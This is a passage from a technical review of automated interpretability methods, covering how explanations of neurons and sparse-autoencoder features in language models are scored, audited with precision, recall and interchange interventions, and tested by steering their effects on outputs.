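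Errors shared by all features don't average out, however many features the researchers test. The three designs' average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.60 to 0.76, a much smaller gap than the one between the highest and lowest draws. If each dictionary gets its own draw, the comparison could easily rank the designs in the wrong order.

The results on Apertus were no more consistent. BatchTopK had the lowest average simulation score of the three designs, 0.51 compared with 0.64 and 0.68, but the highest average detection score. In the experiment on explainers, the same BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.67 on simulation with the same explainer, scorer and collection of texts. The two experiments may have tested different samples of its features, but its two simulation scores differ by about as much as BatchTopK differs from the other designs.

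*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating the evaluation, preferably with several random draws, before attributing a difference in scores to the dictionaries. It suggests requiring an ICC of at least 0.5 and at least twice as much overlap between the top-ranked features as chance would give. A dictionary's average can be stable even when its features fail both thresholds, so they are stricter than a comparison of averages requires. They also don't measure how much the average varies between draws, which reporting the average for each draw would show.

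The study tests whether a score repeats (reliability), not whether it measures what researchers want to know (validity). Low reliability limits validity, because a score's correlation with any other property of the features can't exceed the square root of its reliability. With an ICC of 0.12, the limit is about 0.35. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. For example, a feature that fires on "small" in a random network could get a nearly perfect score on every draw.

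## The Stanford audit of high-scoring explanations

In September 2023, four months after OpenAI released its neuron explanations, Huang and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, tested whether the highest-scoring explanations were right. They checked whether each neuron fired on the words its explanation described and on nothing else, and whether GPT-2 XL used such neurons in tasks that depend on the concept described. They had discussed the method with William Saunders and Henk Tillman of the OpenAI team.

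### From an explanation to a list of words

Huang and colleagues treat an explanation as the set of all strings that fit it. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and endless other phrases, so any test has to use a finite sample. On that sample, the explanation is correct if

a(q) > 0 exactly when q is in the set

where q is a string and a(q) is the neuron's activation on it. If a string spans several tokens, the highest activation counts. A Type I error is a false alarm, in which the string fits the explanation but the neuron doesn't fire. A Type II error is a missed firing, in which the neuron fires on a string that doesn't fit.

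A top-and-random sample rarely contains the texts that would expose a false alarm, so the researchers looked for each kind of error separately:

- To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one.
- To find missed firings, they searched a large collection of text for strings on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fitted the explanation.

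The researchers then checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on explanations about spelling, which a short program could check instead. They removed the invalid sentences and any ambiguous ones.

One neuron had the explanation "days of the week". These four texts show both kinds of error:

| Text | Fits the explanation | Neuron fires |
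|---|---|---|
| "every Wednesday evening" | Yes | Yes |
| "Thursday is usually reserved" | Yes | No |
| "on Google" | No | Yes |
| "on Facebook" | No | Yes |

On these texts, the explanation has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.4

The neuron seems to respond partly to the word "on". It consistently fired on internet platforms that followed "on", and the days it missed did not follow that word. But it also fired on "every Wednesday", so "words after *on*" would not be a complete explanation either.

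### Results for 300 neurons

The audit covered 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Their explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. When the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, the average F1 score was 0, so the explanations do contain information about their neurons. But on average, a neuron failed to activate on about a third of the strings that matched its explanation, and half of the strings that activated it didn't match.

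Many of the false alarms are surprising because the missed word is so similar to one that worked.

| Explanation, shortened | Neuron fired on | Neuron did not fire on |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 |
| Colour-related words | pink | magenta |
| Reflexive pronouns | themselves | herself |
| Verbs related to movement | run | evade |

Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

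Among these neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. With 300 neurons, the 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, so there is no sign that an explanation scoring 0.95 is more accurate than one scoring 0.82. The audit included no low-scoring neurons, so it can't show whether an explanation scoring 0.9 is more accurate than one scoring 0.2. Chance also weakens the correlation, since a precision of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.11 with only 20 generated strings per explanation.

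The missed firings were mostly on strings that were unrelated to the explanation but still formed a coherent group, which suggests that the neurons were polysemantic. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations with missed firings and found at least six where the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the explanation described, such as a neuron for "below" that also fired on "above". For a neuron explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", they wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point". The neuron's activations had a similar distribution on both halves of the pairs. "The size of a change" might have been a good explanation, but GPT-4's covers only minor changes.

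### Does the threshold explain the low scores?

The test counts any activation above zero as a firing, however weak. This seems harsh on explanations that GPT-4 wrote from a neuron's strongest activations. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, criticise the audit for using a single threshold, and also for its small generated test sets and for ignoring negative activations. (Negative activations matter less in GPT-2 XL, whose activation function never goes far below zero.)

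A threshold of zero penalizes recall but makes precision as high as possible. Raising the threshold to 2 would turn some successes into false alarms but no false alarms into successes, so the precision of 0.64 is generous in this respect.

Recall could rise with a higher threshold, since many weak firings would no longer count. The researchers partially checked this by training a linear probe, a formula that multiplies the neuron's activation by a weight, adds a constant, and counts the neuron as firing if the result is positive. For a single neuron, this amounts to choosing a better threshold. They also trained probes on several neurons at once, choosing those in the same layer whose explanations were most similar in meaning.

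| Neurons and threshold | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons chosen by explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 neuron, threshold of zero | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 neuron, with probe | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 neurons, with probe | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 neurons, with probe | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 neurons, with probe | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The probe raises the F1 score of single neurons only from 0.56 to 0.60. It was trained to make the activations as informative as possible about the explanation, not to maximise F1, so another threshold might give a somewhat higher score. Still, using zero as the threshold seems to account for little of the error.

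*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* argues that explanations should cover a neuron's whole activation range, including weak activations. It cites research showing that explanations based only on the strongest activations are easy to manipulate.

How the researchers built the test set probably matters more. Precision gives each of GPT-3.5's 20 strings equal weight, whereas in ordinary text a few common words account for most cases. A colour neuron that fires on "red" and "blue" but not on "magenta" or "mauve" would have a precision of 0.5 on those four words and a much higher precision on web text. Recall depends on how the researchers sampled the neuron's firings. The figures of 0.64 and 0.50 therefore don't measure how often the explanations are wrong on ordinary text.

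Oikarinen and colleagues criticise the audit for not justifying its choice of F1. But F1 passed both of their tests with damaged labels, and they describe the audit's findings as in line with their own. The audit's conclusion that a simulation score above 0.8 doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation is well supported.

### Swapping a neuron's activation between two inputs

To test whether the model uses a neuron, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which give the neuron the activation it has on a different input. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after Y is":

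1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. The model answers 2001.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", to which it would normally answer 2024, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. See whether the answer changes to 2001.

If it does, the neuron carries the information about the year that the model uses to answer. If the answer is still 2024, it doesn't, at least for this task. With b for the input the model is processing (the base) and s for the input that supplies the activation (the source), the condition for success is

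answer(b, with a set to a(s)) = answer(s)

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs that meet this condition. If the answer follows the source in 64 of 256 pairs, the accuracy is 25%. The model has to be able to do the task, because otherwise its inability could cause a failure.

An experimenter could also set the neuron to an arbitrary number, but most such numbers never occur in normal use, and the model's response to them may not reveal much. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark by the same lead researcher, gives this as the reason for taking the value from a real input. It also uses swaps to check that a unit carries only one kind of information. If a value taken from a text about Tokyo changes the model's answer for the continent of Paris to Asia, the model should still answer that the language of Paris is French.

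### Choosing neurons by their explanations

The audit's actual experiments used 12 tasks, two for each of six concepts. Together, the concepts cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations, or 27%.

| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting miles to kilometres; comparing two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Choosing the right tense; telling verbs with objects from verbs without |
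| Locations | 4% | Naming a country's capital; naming a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choosing "he" or "she"; naming a governor's state |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choosing the right tense; naming the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Making a verb agree; making a pronoun agree |

For each task, the researchers made 256 pairs of inputs and swapped the activations of groups of neurons. They chose the groups at random, by how well GPT-4's explanations matched the concept, or by measured activations. The last method picked neurons that were highly active on the relevant words in the test inputs and barely active on the other words. Groups ranged from 1% to 100% of the neurons. The researchers swapped activations at the word in question in the first half of the model, and at the last token of the prompt in the second half.

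Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random neurons but still far worse than those chosen using measured activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best-matching activations accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Swapping later layers had an effect only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together.

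Looking up which neurons GPT-4 described as verb neurons would therefore be almost no help to someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles verbs. This is the most useful result of the causal test, because the test applied the same swaps and tasks to random neurons.

However, the comparison is less fair for rare concepts. If explanations that mention plurals are spread evenly over the model, each layer of 6,400 neurons has about six of them. The smallest group is 1% of a layer, or 64 neurons, so at least nine-tenths of its neurons must have explanations about something else. Numbers, the only concept for which GPT-4's explanations helped, also has the most explanations, about 830 per layer. But the explanations didn't help for verbs, which have about 580 per layer, so a shortage of relevant neurons can't explain every failure.

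Neurons whose measured activations tracked a concept had a large effect on the answers, which complicates the audit's message. Explanations are supposed to predict activations, so GPT-4's may have failed the causal test because they predicted activations inaccurately, not because activations are uninformative about effects. Huang and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising given the explanations' low precision and recall. The comparison with measured activations has two weaknesses as evidence for this view. The activation method used the test inputs, which GPT-4 never saw. Its effect was also strongest in the first layer, where a swap may do little more than replace one word with another before the model has done much processing.

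### Why a single neuron rarely changes the answer

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. This is weak evidence against the explanations, because most neurons with perfect explanations would probably give the same result. When one neuron is swapped, the other 6,399 in its layer keep their activations for 2023, and the model can easily get the year from them.

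The swap can also fail because of how the test is designed. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers filled the prompts with strings that fit the explanation, so both inputs in a pair would contain a number, for example. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on every year and 0 on everything else. "Years" explains it perfectly, but its activation is the same for 2000 and 2023, so swapping changes nothing, even if the model depends on this neuron to recognise years. The swap can succeed only if the neuron encodes which year it is. Swapping in the activation from a prompt without a year would be a better test of a neuron that only signals "this is a year".

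Later work found single neurons with clear effects on a model's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They estimated each neuron's contribution to the output from its activation and the output's sensitivity to that activation. The method of Choi and colleagues had explained one neuron with a large contribution as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Rescaling that neuron's activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

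The explanation fits the effect well here, but the researchers found the neuron by its contribution and looked at the explanation afterwards. In the Dallas example, they started with 257 neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful explanations. The case shows that a single neuron can matter, but not how often someone could find such a neuron from its explanation alone.

The audit's estimate that a concept takes hundreds of neurons also looks too high for some tasks. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons almost fully accounted for Llama's choice between singular and plural verbs. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) reports steering models with as few as 4 to 32 neurons spread over several layers. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models built to have sparse activations, and reports that amplifying one neuron associated with "work" made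 a model write much more about work.

If removing one group of neurons changes a model's answer, removing a different group may change it too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) discusses an experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. The paper raises the question of whether removing 17 neurons, or four completely different ones, would have been enough.

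Huang and colleagues concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong thing to explain, and that researchers should look for concepts spread over many neurons. The RAVEL benchmark supports this only in part. On prompts the methods had not seen, choosing individual positions in Llama 2's internal state scored 49.8%, while training a combination of positions to give the right results when values are swapped scored 57.3%. Sparse autoencoder features, which were trained without information about the right results, scored 46.8%. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe's *MIB* (2025) likewise found that trained combinations did best and that autoencoder features did no better than neurons. Moving from neurons to features therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem the audit found.

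### The closest thing to a replication

Puri and colleagues ran both kinds of test on newer models. They took 1,000 random neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the explanations by Choi and colleagues, and compared the 10% with the highest simulation scores with the whole sample. The top neurons did only marginally better on two measures:

- Clarity, which is high if texts written to fit the explanation activate the neuron more strongly than random texts do.
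- Responsiveness, which is high if natural texts that fit the explanation activate it more strongly than those that don't.

The top neurons did worse than average on purity, which tests whether a neuron's strong activations occur only on texts that fit the explanation. Purity covers every possible threshold, so this result doesn't depend on counting weak activations as firings. The comparison also includes low-scoring neurons, unlike the audit's correlation of −0.1. The top neurons may have done worse partly because Choi and colleagues had trained their explainer on explanations selected for high simulation scores.

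For the causal test, Puri and colleagues multiplied a unit's activation by various factors and had GPT-4o-mini judge how often the model's text then contained the concept in the explanation. With R₀ for that share when the unit is off and R for the highest share with any factor, the score, if positive, is

(R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

If the concept appears in 2% of texts when the unit is off and in at most 3% when it is on, the score is about 0.01. Neurons in Gemma-2-2B had average scores of roughly this size, between 0.009 and 0.025 in the four layers tested. Autoencoder features averaged about 0.17.

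The low figure for neurons agrees with the audit, but the gap between neurons and features is partly due to the method. The researchers multiplied each neuron's activation on a random text, whereas for each feature they multiplied the highest activation found in a large dataset. A neuron that barely activates on the random text still has a low activation after it is multiplied by ten, so it is less likely to show an effect. The score also misses neurons whose role is to suppress a concept.

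### What does "related to" include?

Some of the mismatch between an explanation and its neuron comes from ambiguous wording. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues give the example "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items could be pizza toppings, all Italian food, or both. They also cite "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on question marks.

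How an explanation is read affects its score. The score for "dates", for example, depends on whether the simulator treats "June" as a date. Even the researchers' own example, "years between 2000 and 2003", needed a footnote to clarify that 2000 and 2003 count, and they remark that explanations "often need their own explanations".

Vagueness is useful in conversation because people can cover a lot in few words and ask when something is unclear, but a reader of 300,000 stored explanations can't ask GPT-4 what it meant. The audit's scores understate this problem because the researchers removed the ambiguous test items.

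One remedy would be a restricted form of English with fixed rules for words such as "related" and "specifically". Huang and colleagues object that readers would need training to understand it, so it would lose the main advantage of ordinary language. They argue that it would be better to use a formal language that already has exact rules, such as a programming language. Atkinson and Feucht agree that the form of explanations is an open question, and think the field's hard problems are mainly conceptual.

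### Explanations as patterns and programs

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, took up this proposal with a small formal language for describing features, built from three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color". A lexeme matches all forms of a word, so the lexeme for "color" also matches "colors" and "coloring". A field matches a category of meaning, so the field for "color" matches "red" and "blue". Writers can combine these elements in sequence, make them optional or limit them to a context, so that "Green" matches in "Green Party" but not in "green apple".

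GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for features of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B in this formal language and in ordinary English. The formal explanations were about as accurate as the English ones, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard ways of writing explanations in English. They were also more consistent across features that behaved alike.

The language makes an explanation's structure exact but leaves some of its content vague. A symbol for "pizza" clearly excludes pasta, but a field for "Italian food" may or may not include tomatoes, so a language model has to judge what matches.

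*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) went further and used Python programs to explain attention heads instead of neurons. For each head, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of which earlier tokens the head drew on at each position, and the model wrote a program to predict this pattern from the text alone. They then compared the predicted and actual patterns on new texts. The best programs' predictions overlapped with the real patterns by 69% on average in GPT-2 small and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

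A program can also replace the head it describes, which directly tests the explanation's causal claim. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16%. Replacing fewer than a tenth of the heads with programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000%.

Many heads attend mainly to the first token and contribute little, which makes some of this success less impressive. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs worked no better than deleting them until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best-fitting program was one that Claude had written for a different head, so a good fit doesn't show that a program describes what is distinctive about that head. The programs also predict only where a head takes information from, while the original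 network still determines what information the head passes on.

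## Explaining a unit by its effects

Some features fire on texts that have little in common, yet have a simple effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers. Activating this feature makes the model write words associated with reputation. It tends to fire where such words are already likely to come next, perhaps after "The scandal damaged the bank's" or "As a surgeon she was highly". These invented fragments share no subject or key word. The feature's detection score was 0.6, not far above chance.

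The Pythia feature that promotes "she" and "her" is another example. To describe such a feature by its inputs, an explainer has to approximate everything the model computes before the feature's layer. Paulo and colleagues expect this to become harder as the models under study become more capable, while the effect on the output may stay easy to describe. The forum post *Automating interpretability with agents* points out that EleutherAI's standard software can't identify these features because it doesn't examine which tokens they promote.

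### How intervention scoring works

Paulo and colleagues explained features by their effects and tested the explanations with a method they called intervention scoring. For each feature, they took 40 passages that activate it, from weakly to strongly, and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature fires. They gave ten of these prompts to the explainer and used the other 30 for the test.

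The researchers raised the feature's activation and gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, a list of the next tokens that became more likely. In a worked example from the explainer's instructions, raising the activation after the prompt "Given 4x is less than 10," made "4" more likely by 0.11 and "10" by 0.04. After "For some reason", it made "one" more likely by 0.14. The explanation given in the example is "numbers".

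The test then has four steps:

1. Gemma continues a prompt by up to eight tokens as it normally would.
2. Gemma continues the same prompt again while the experimenter adds a fixed amount to the feature's activation, from the last prompt token onwards.
3. The scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, reads each text followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The experimenter records how probable the scorer finds the explanation as the next words.
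4. The experimenter subtracts the two log probabilities and averages the result over the prompts.

With z for the explanation, the score is

S = average of [log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

Suppose the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.1% after the normal text and 2% after the altered one. The difference in log probability is log 20, or about 3.0. If the probability is the same after both texts, the difference is zero.

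Unlike a simulator, this scorer reads text and predicts the explanation, so the score depends on how likely the explanation was to begin with. Because a probability can't rise above 1, the log-probability of an explanation that starts at 10% can gain at most 2.3 nats, while one that starts at 0.1% can gain up to 6.9. Vague, common phrases therefore have a lower maximum score.

### Why interventions need the same strength

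A strong enough intervention on a feature can make a model produce the same few words whatever the prompt. The effect is then trivial to describe, even if the feature normally has no such effect. Comparing a strong intervention on one feature with a weak one on another would mostly measure the difference in strength.

Adding the same number to every feature doesn't solve this, because some features change the output far more than others. Paulo and colleagues instead matched the size of the change in the output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the normal distribution over next tokens and Q is the altered one, then

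KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

If a model normally splits its probability evenly between two tokens, a shift to 60% and 40% gives a KL divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 90% and 10% gives 0.51. The researchers set a target for the average divergence over the prompts, then adjusted the amount they added to each feature until the average was within about 10% of the target.

### Two controls and a comparison with fuzzing

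High scores could still occur because strange text raises the probability the scorer assigns to any explanation. Paulo and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the explanations among features. They also replaced the trained autoencoder with one made of 131,072 random directions. Real features with their own explanations scored higher than either control, especially under stronger interventions. The random directions had no describable effect, even in late layers.

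The second control used random features in a trained model, so it doesn't show whether intervention scores would distinguish an untrained model from a trained one. Heap and colleagues found that fuzzing scores for the two overlapped.

In layer 32, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores on average. Many features that looked uninterpretable from their activating texts had effects that were easy to describe. Fuzzing graded an explanation of each feature's inputs, and intervention scoring graded a separate explanation of its effects. The comparison therefore shows only that a feature that is easy to describe in one way is not usually easy to describe in the other. It is not evidence that good explanations of inputs predict effects badly.

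The correlation between intervention and fuzzing scores also varied with depth. There was almost none in early layers, because their intervention scores were all low. There was little in the last layer either, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

### Reading a description off the vocabulary

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) introduces two ways to describe a unit's effects that take less compute. Both use logits, the scores for each token that a model converts into probabilities.

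The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. A model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix W_U, which has one row of weights per token. VocabProj applies this step directly to the feature's direction d:

w = W_U × LayerNorm(d)

Suppose the feature's direction d is (2, 1) and the rows for "war" and "the" are (3, 1) and (0, 1). Without LayerNorm, the model's usual rescaling before the last step, their dot products with d are 7 and 1, so the feature promotes "war" more than "the". GPT-4o mini writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. VocabProj ignores what the layers between the feature and the output do to d, which may be why its descriptions predicted effects worse in early layers.

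The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random passages with the feature held at a high value. It averages the change in each token's logit and gives the explainer the most affected tokens. This measures the feature's actual effect, but only at the chosen strength and on those passages.

Explaining a feature can require describing both the text that activates it and the words it promotes. For example, one feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Either description alone is incomplete, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

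### Separate tests for inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues graded every description twice. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. This test is lenient. For the feature that fires only on "don't stop", the description "the word stop" would pass if just one of the first five sentences contained "don't stop" and none of the other five did.

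In the output test, the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the feature held at several strengths, chosen to produce fixed KL divergences. It did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. The Gemma features come from autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The neurons come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

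| Basis of the description | Gemma features, input | Gemma features, output | Llama neurons, input | Llama neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Activating texts, best of several by simulation score | – | – | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three kinds of evidence | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |

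The second row contains the descriptions by Choi and colleagues. Selecting them for high simulation scores produced the best result on the input test, but they did only about 6 points better than guessing on the output test. That low score partly reflects how hard the neurons' effects were to recognise from any description, since even VocabProj reached only 45.8%.

Output-based descriptions did not always do better. On residual-stream features of Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions from activating texts passed the output test 71.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for TokenChange and 64.2% for VocabProj. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the output test as fairly noisy. Both tests are still used, for example in *SAEExplainer* (2026).

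The researchers then compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions matched for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

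Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The team took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning they had never fired on its texts, and built prompts from the tokens the features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features, but only 9% of those from autoencoders trained on the outputs of MLP layers, the parts of the model that contain its neurons. Most of the successful prompts were only the start token and one other token. They show that a feature can fire, but they rarely resemble ordinary text.

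Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a description made of tokens can't capture everything. For instance, a feature that tracks a token's position in the text may not promote any set of words that reveals this.

### An agent with three tests to pass

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DAFI, an agent that has to explain a feature's inputs, its effects, and the connection between them. The agent is a language model that chooses its own experiments. It can search for tokens that activate the feature, change the feature's activation in different contexts, and revise its explanation over up to ten rounds.

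Their running example is a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The input part of the explanation is about cats, the output part is about affectionate words, and the functional part says that mentions of cats make affectionate language more likely. All three parts have to pass:

- **Input:** at least 80% of prompts written to fit the description must activate the feature, and at least 80% of similar prompts just outside it must not.
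- **Output:** the description must score at least 0.5 on the tokens whose logits change.
- **Functional:** a language model must rate the proposed connection at least 4 out of 5.

This input test is stricter than the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues used. The explanation "the word stop" would probably fail it, because the feature would stay inactive on most sentences that contain "stop" but not "don't".

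The output score is the share of the total logit increase that falls on tokens the description covers, minus a penalty for covered tokens that the feature suppresses. Suppose the intervention raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 3. "Affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", which account for 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. "Words that describe animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 3)/6, or 0.33, and fails. Liu and colleagues added the penalty because an earlier version of the score rewarded descriptions broad enough to cover everything.

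The agent was tested on 250 features of Gemma-2-2B, 50 from each of five layers. Its first attempts passed all three tests for only 20 features. The first input descriptions were mostly good, with average shares of 0.87 and 0.80, but the output score averaged only 0.33 and the functional rating 3.0. After revision, 200 features passed all three tests. Another 15 passed the input and output tests but failed the functional test, which means their input and output descriptions had no convincing connection. The remaining 35 failed the input test, the output test or both.

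The rise from 20 to 200 probably overstates the improvement in the explanations. After a failure, the agent may rewrite the test prompts or change the contexts for the intervention, and it keeps its best round. Some of the gain could therefore come from easier tests or from luck. The count also depends on the pass mark, since requiring a functional rating of 5 would leave 41 passes instead of 200.

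DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the explanations, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge them again. The two models agreed on 87% of the pass decisions for output and 80% of those for function. Two of the researchers also rated the functional explanations of 40 features without seeing the scores. One agreed with DeepSeek's pass decisions on 38 features and the other on 37.

The study's most relevant result is how the two ends compare for the 215 features that passed both tests.

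| Relation | Share | Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

For about 71% of these features, the input description did not name the same concept as the effect. This share is uncertain because the two human raters agreed on the relation for only 70% of the features they checked. For many of the connected pairs, a person who knew only the input description might predict the effect fairly well, though nobody tested this here. For example, one feature fires on trucks and promotes "load" and "freight", and another fires on currencies and promotes the names of countries.

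### What interventions can miss or distort

Large interventions may push a model into states it never reaches by itself, and the result then describes how the model fails rather than how it normally works. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried to steer Gemma-2-2B by amplifying features. The quality of the results fell at strengths above 2, and from 3 upwards the model mostly repeated tokens.

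Matching the KL divergence limits how much an intervention changes the model's output, but a modest change can still come from an unnatural internal state. Copying the unit's activation from another real input, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids values that the unit never takes, but the copied value may still not fit with the rest of the model's state.

Weak interventions cause the opposite problem. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the strongest intervention tested failed to steer 2.7% of the selected features in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model and 46% in layer 36, even though all of these features had already shown some measurable effect on the output. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a feature does nothing.

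Conclusions can also depend on how researchers choose the steering strength and judge the text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measured whether a feature's effect on the output matches the tokens its direction favours, and found that removing features with a poor match made steering more successful. Liu and colleagues did not get this benefit on Gemma-2-2B, but they used a different judge, different instructions and a different rule for choosing the strength, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

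Most of these tests look only at the next few words, so they can miss effects that appear much later, however strongly the feature is amplified. If the neuron for full stops adds one to a count of sentences, amplifying it might change nothing until the model has to say how many sentences it has written, long after the eight tokens that intervention scoring examines. Features in early layers get low intervention scores, perhaps because they do little that people can describe, or perhaps because they supply information that later layers transform before it affects any word. Effects also depend on the prompt, since a feature that turns business competition into "trade war" may have no visible effect after "I think".

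### What an input score reveals about causal role

An input score depends only on the part of the model that runs before the unit. Replacing every later layer with random weights would leave the score unchanged but change the unit's effect on the output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations generally cannot determine what an intervention will do, even when the model's outputs are recorded alongside them. For example, suppose a model has two internal numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 on every observed text. The formulas "output = x₁" and "output = x₁ + 5x₂" then fit the data equally well. But raising x₂ by 1 would leave the output unchanged under the first formula and increase it by 5 under the second.

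In the study's data, the typical steering intervention lay almost entirely outside the range of variation the prompts produced. This is weak evidence that steering creates impossible states, because each group had at most 11 prompts, which can vary in at most 10 independent directions out of thousands, and more prompts would cover more directions.

Guo and colleagues also give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. They ranked 39 features by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers. Switching off the top feature barely changed the probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the pattern was similar across four pairs of models and autoencoders. A linear regression on activations correctly predicted the direction of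 the effect for only 17% to 35% of the features that had one. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the internal state, were correct for 91% to 97%.

Association can help find influential features, but not consistently. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested features selected for their link to a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, changing these features moved the margin between answers by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. In another, the random features had a larger effect than the selected ones, 0.237 compared with 0.154.

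An explanation with a high input score describes what makes a unit fire and offers a reasonable first guess about the unit's effect. Some features promote the concept they respond to, and many others promote something related. Confirming that guess still requires an intervention, and for the neurons in Llama it was hardly better than chance.

A low input score is even weaker evidence about a unit's causal role. The score may be low for reasons such as a poor explainer, a polysemantic unit, or a unit that responds to what the model is about to write. The negative relation with fuzzing is too weak to distinguish these cases. The "reputation" feature has a clear effect on Gemma's output, but a feature with no effect could have the same detection score of 0.6.
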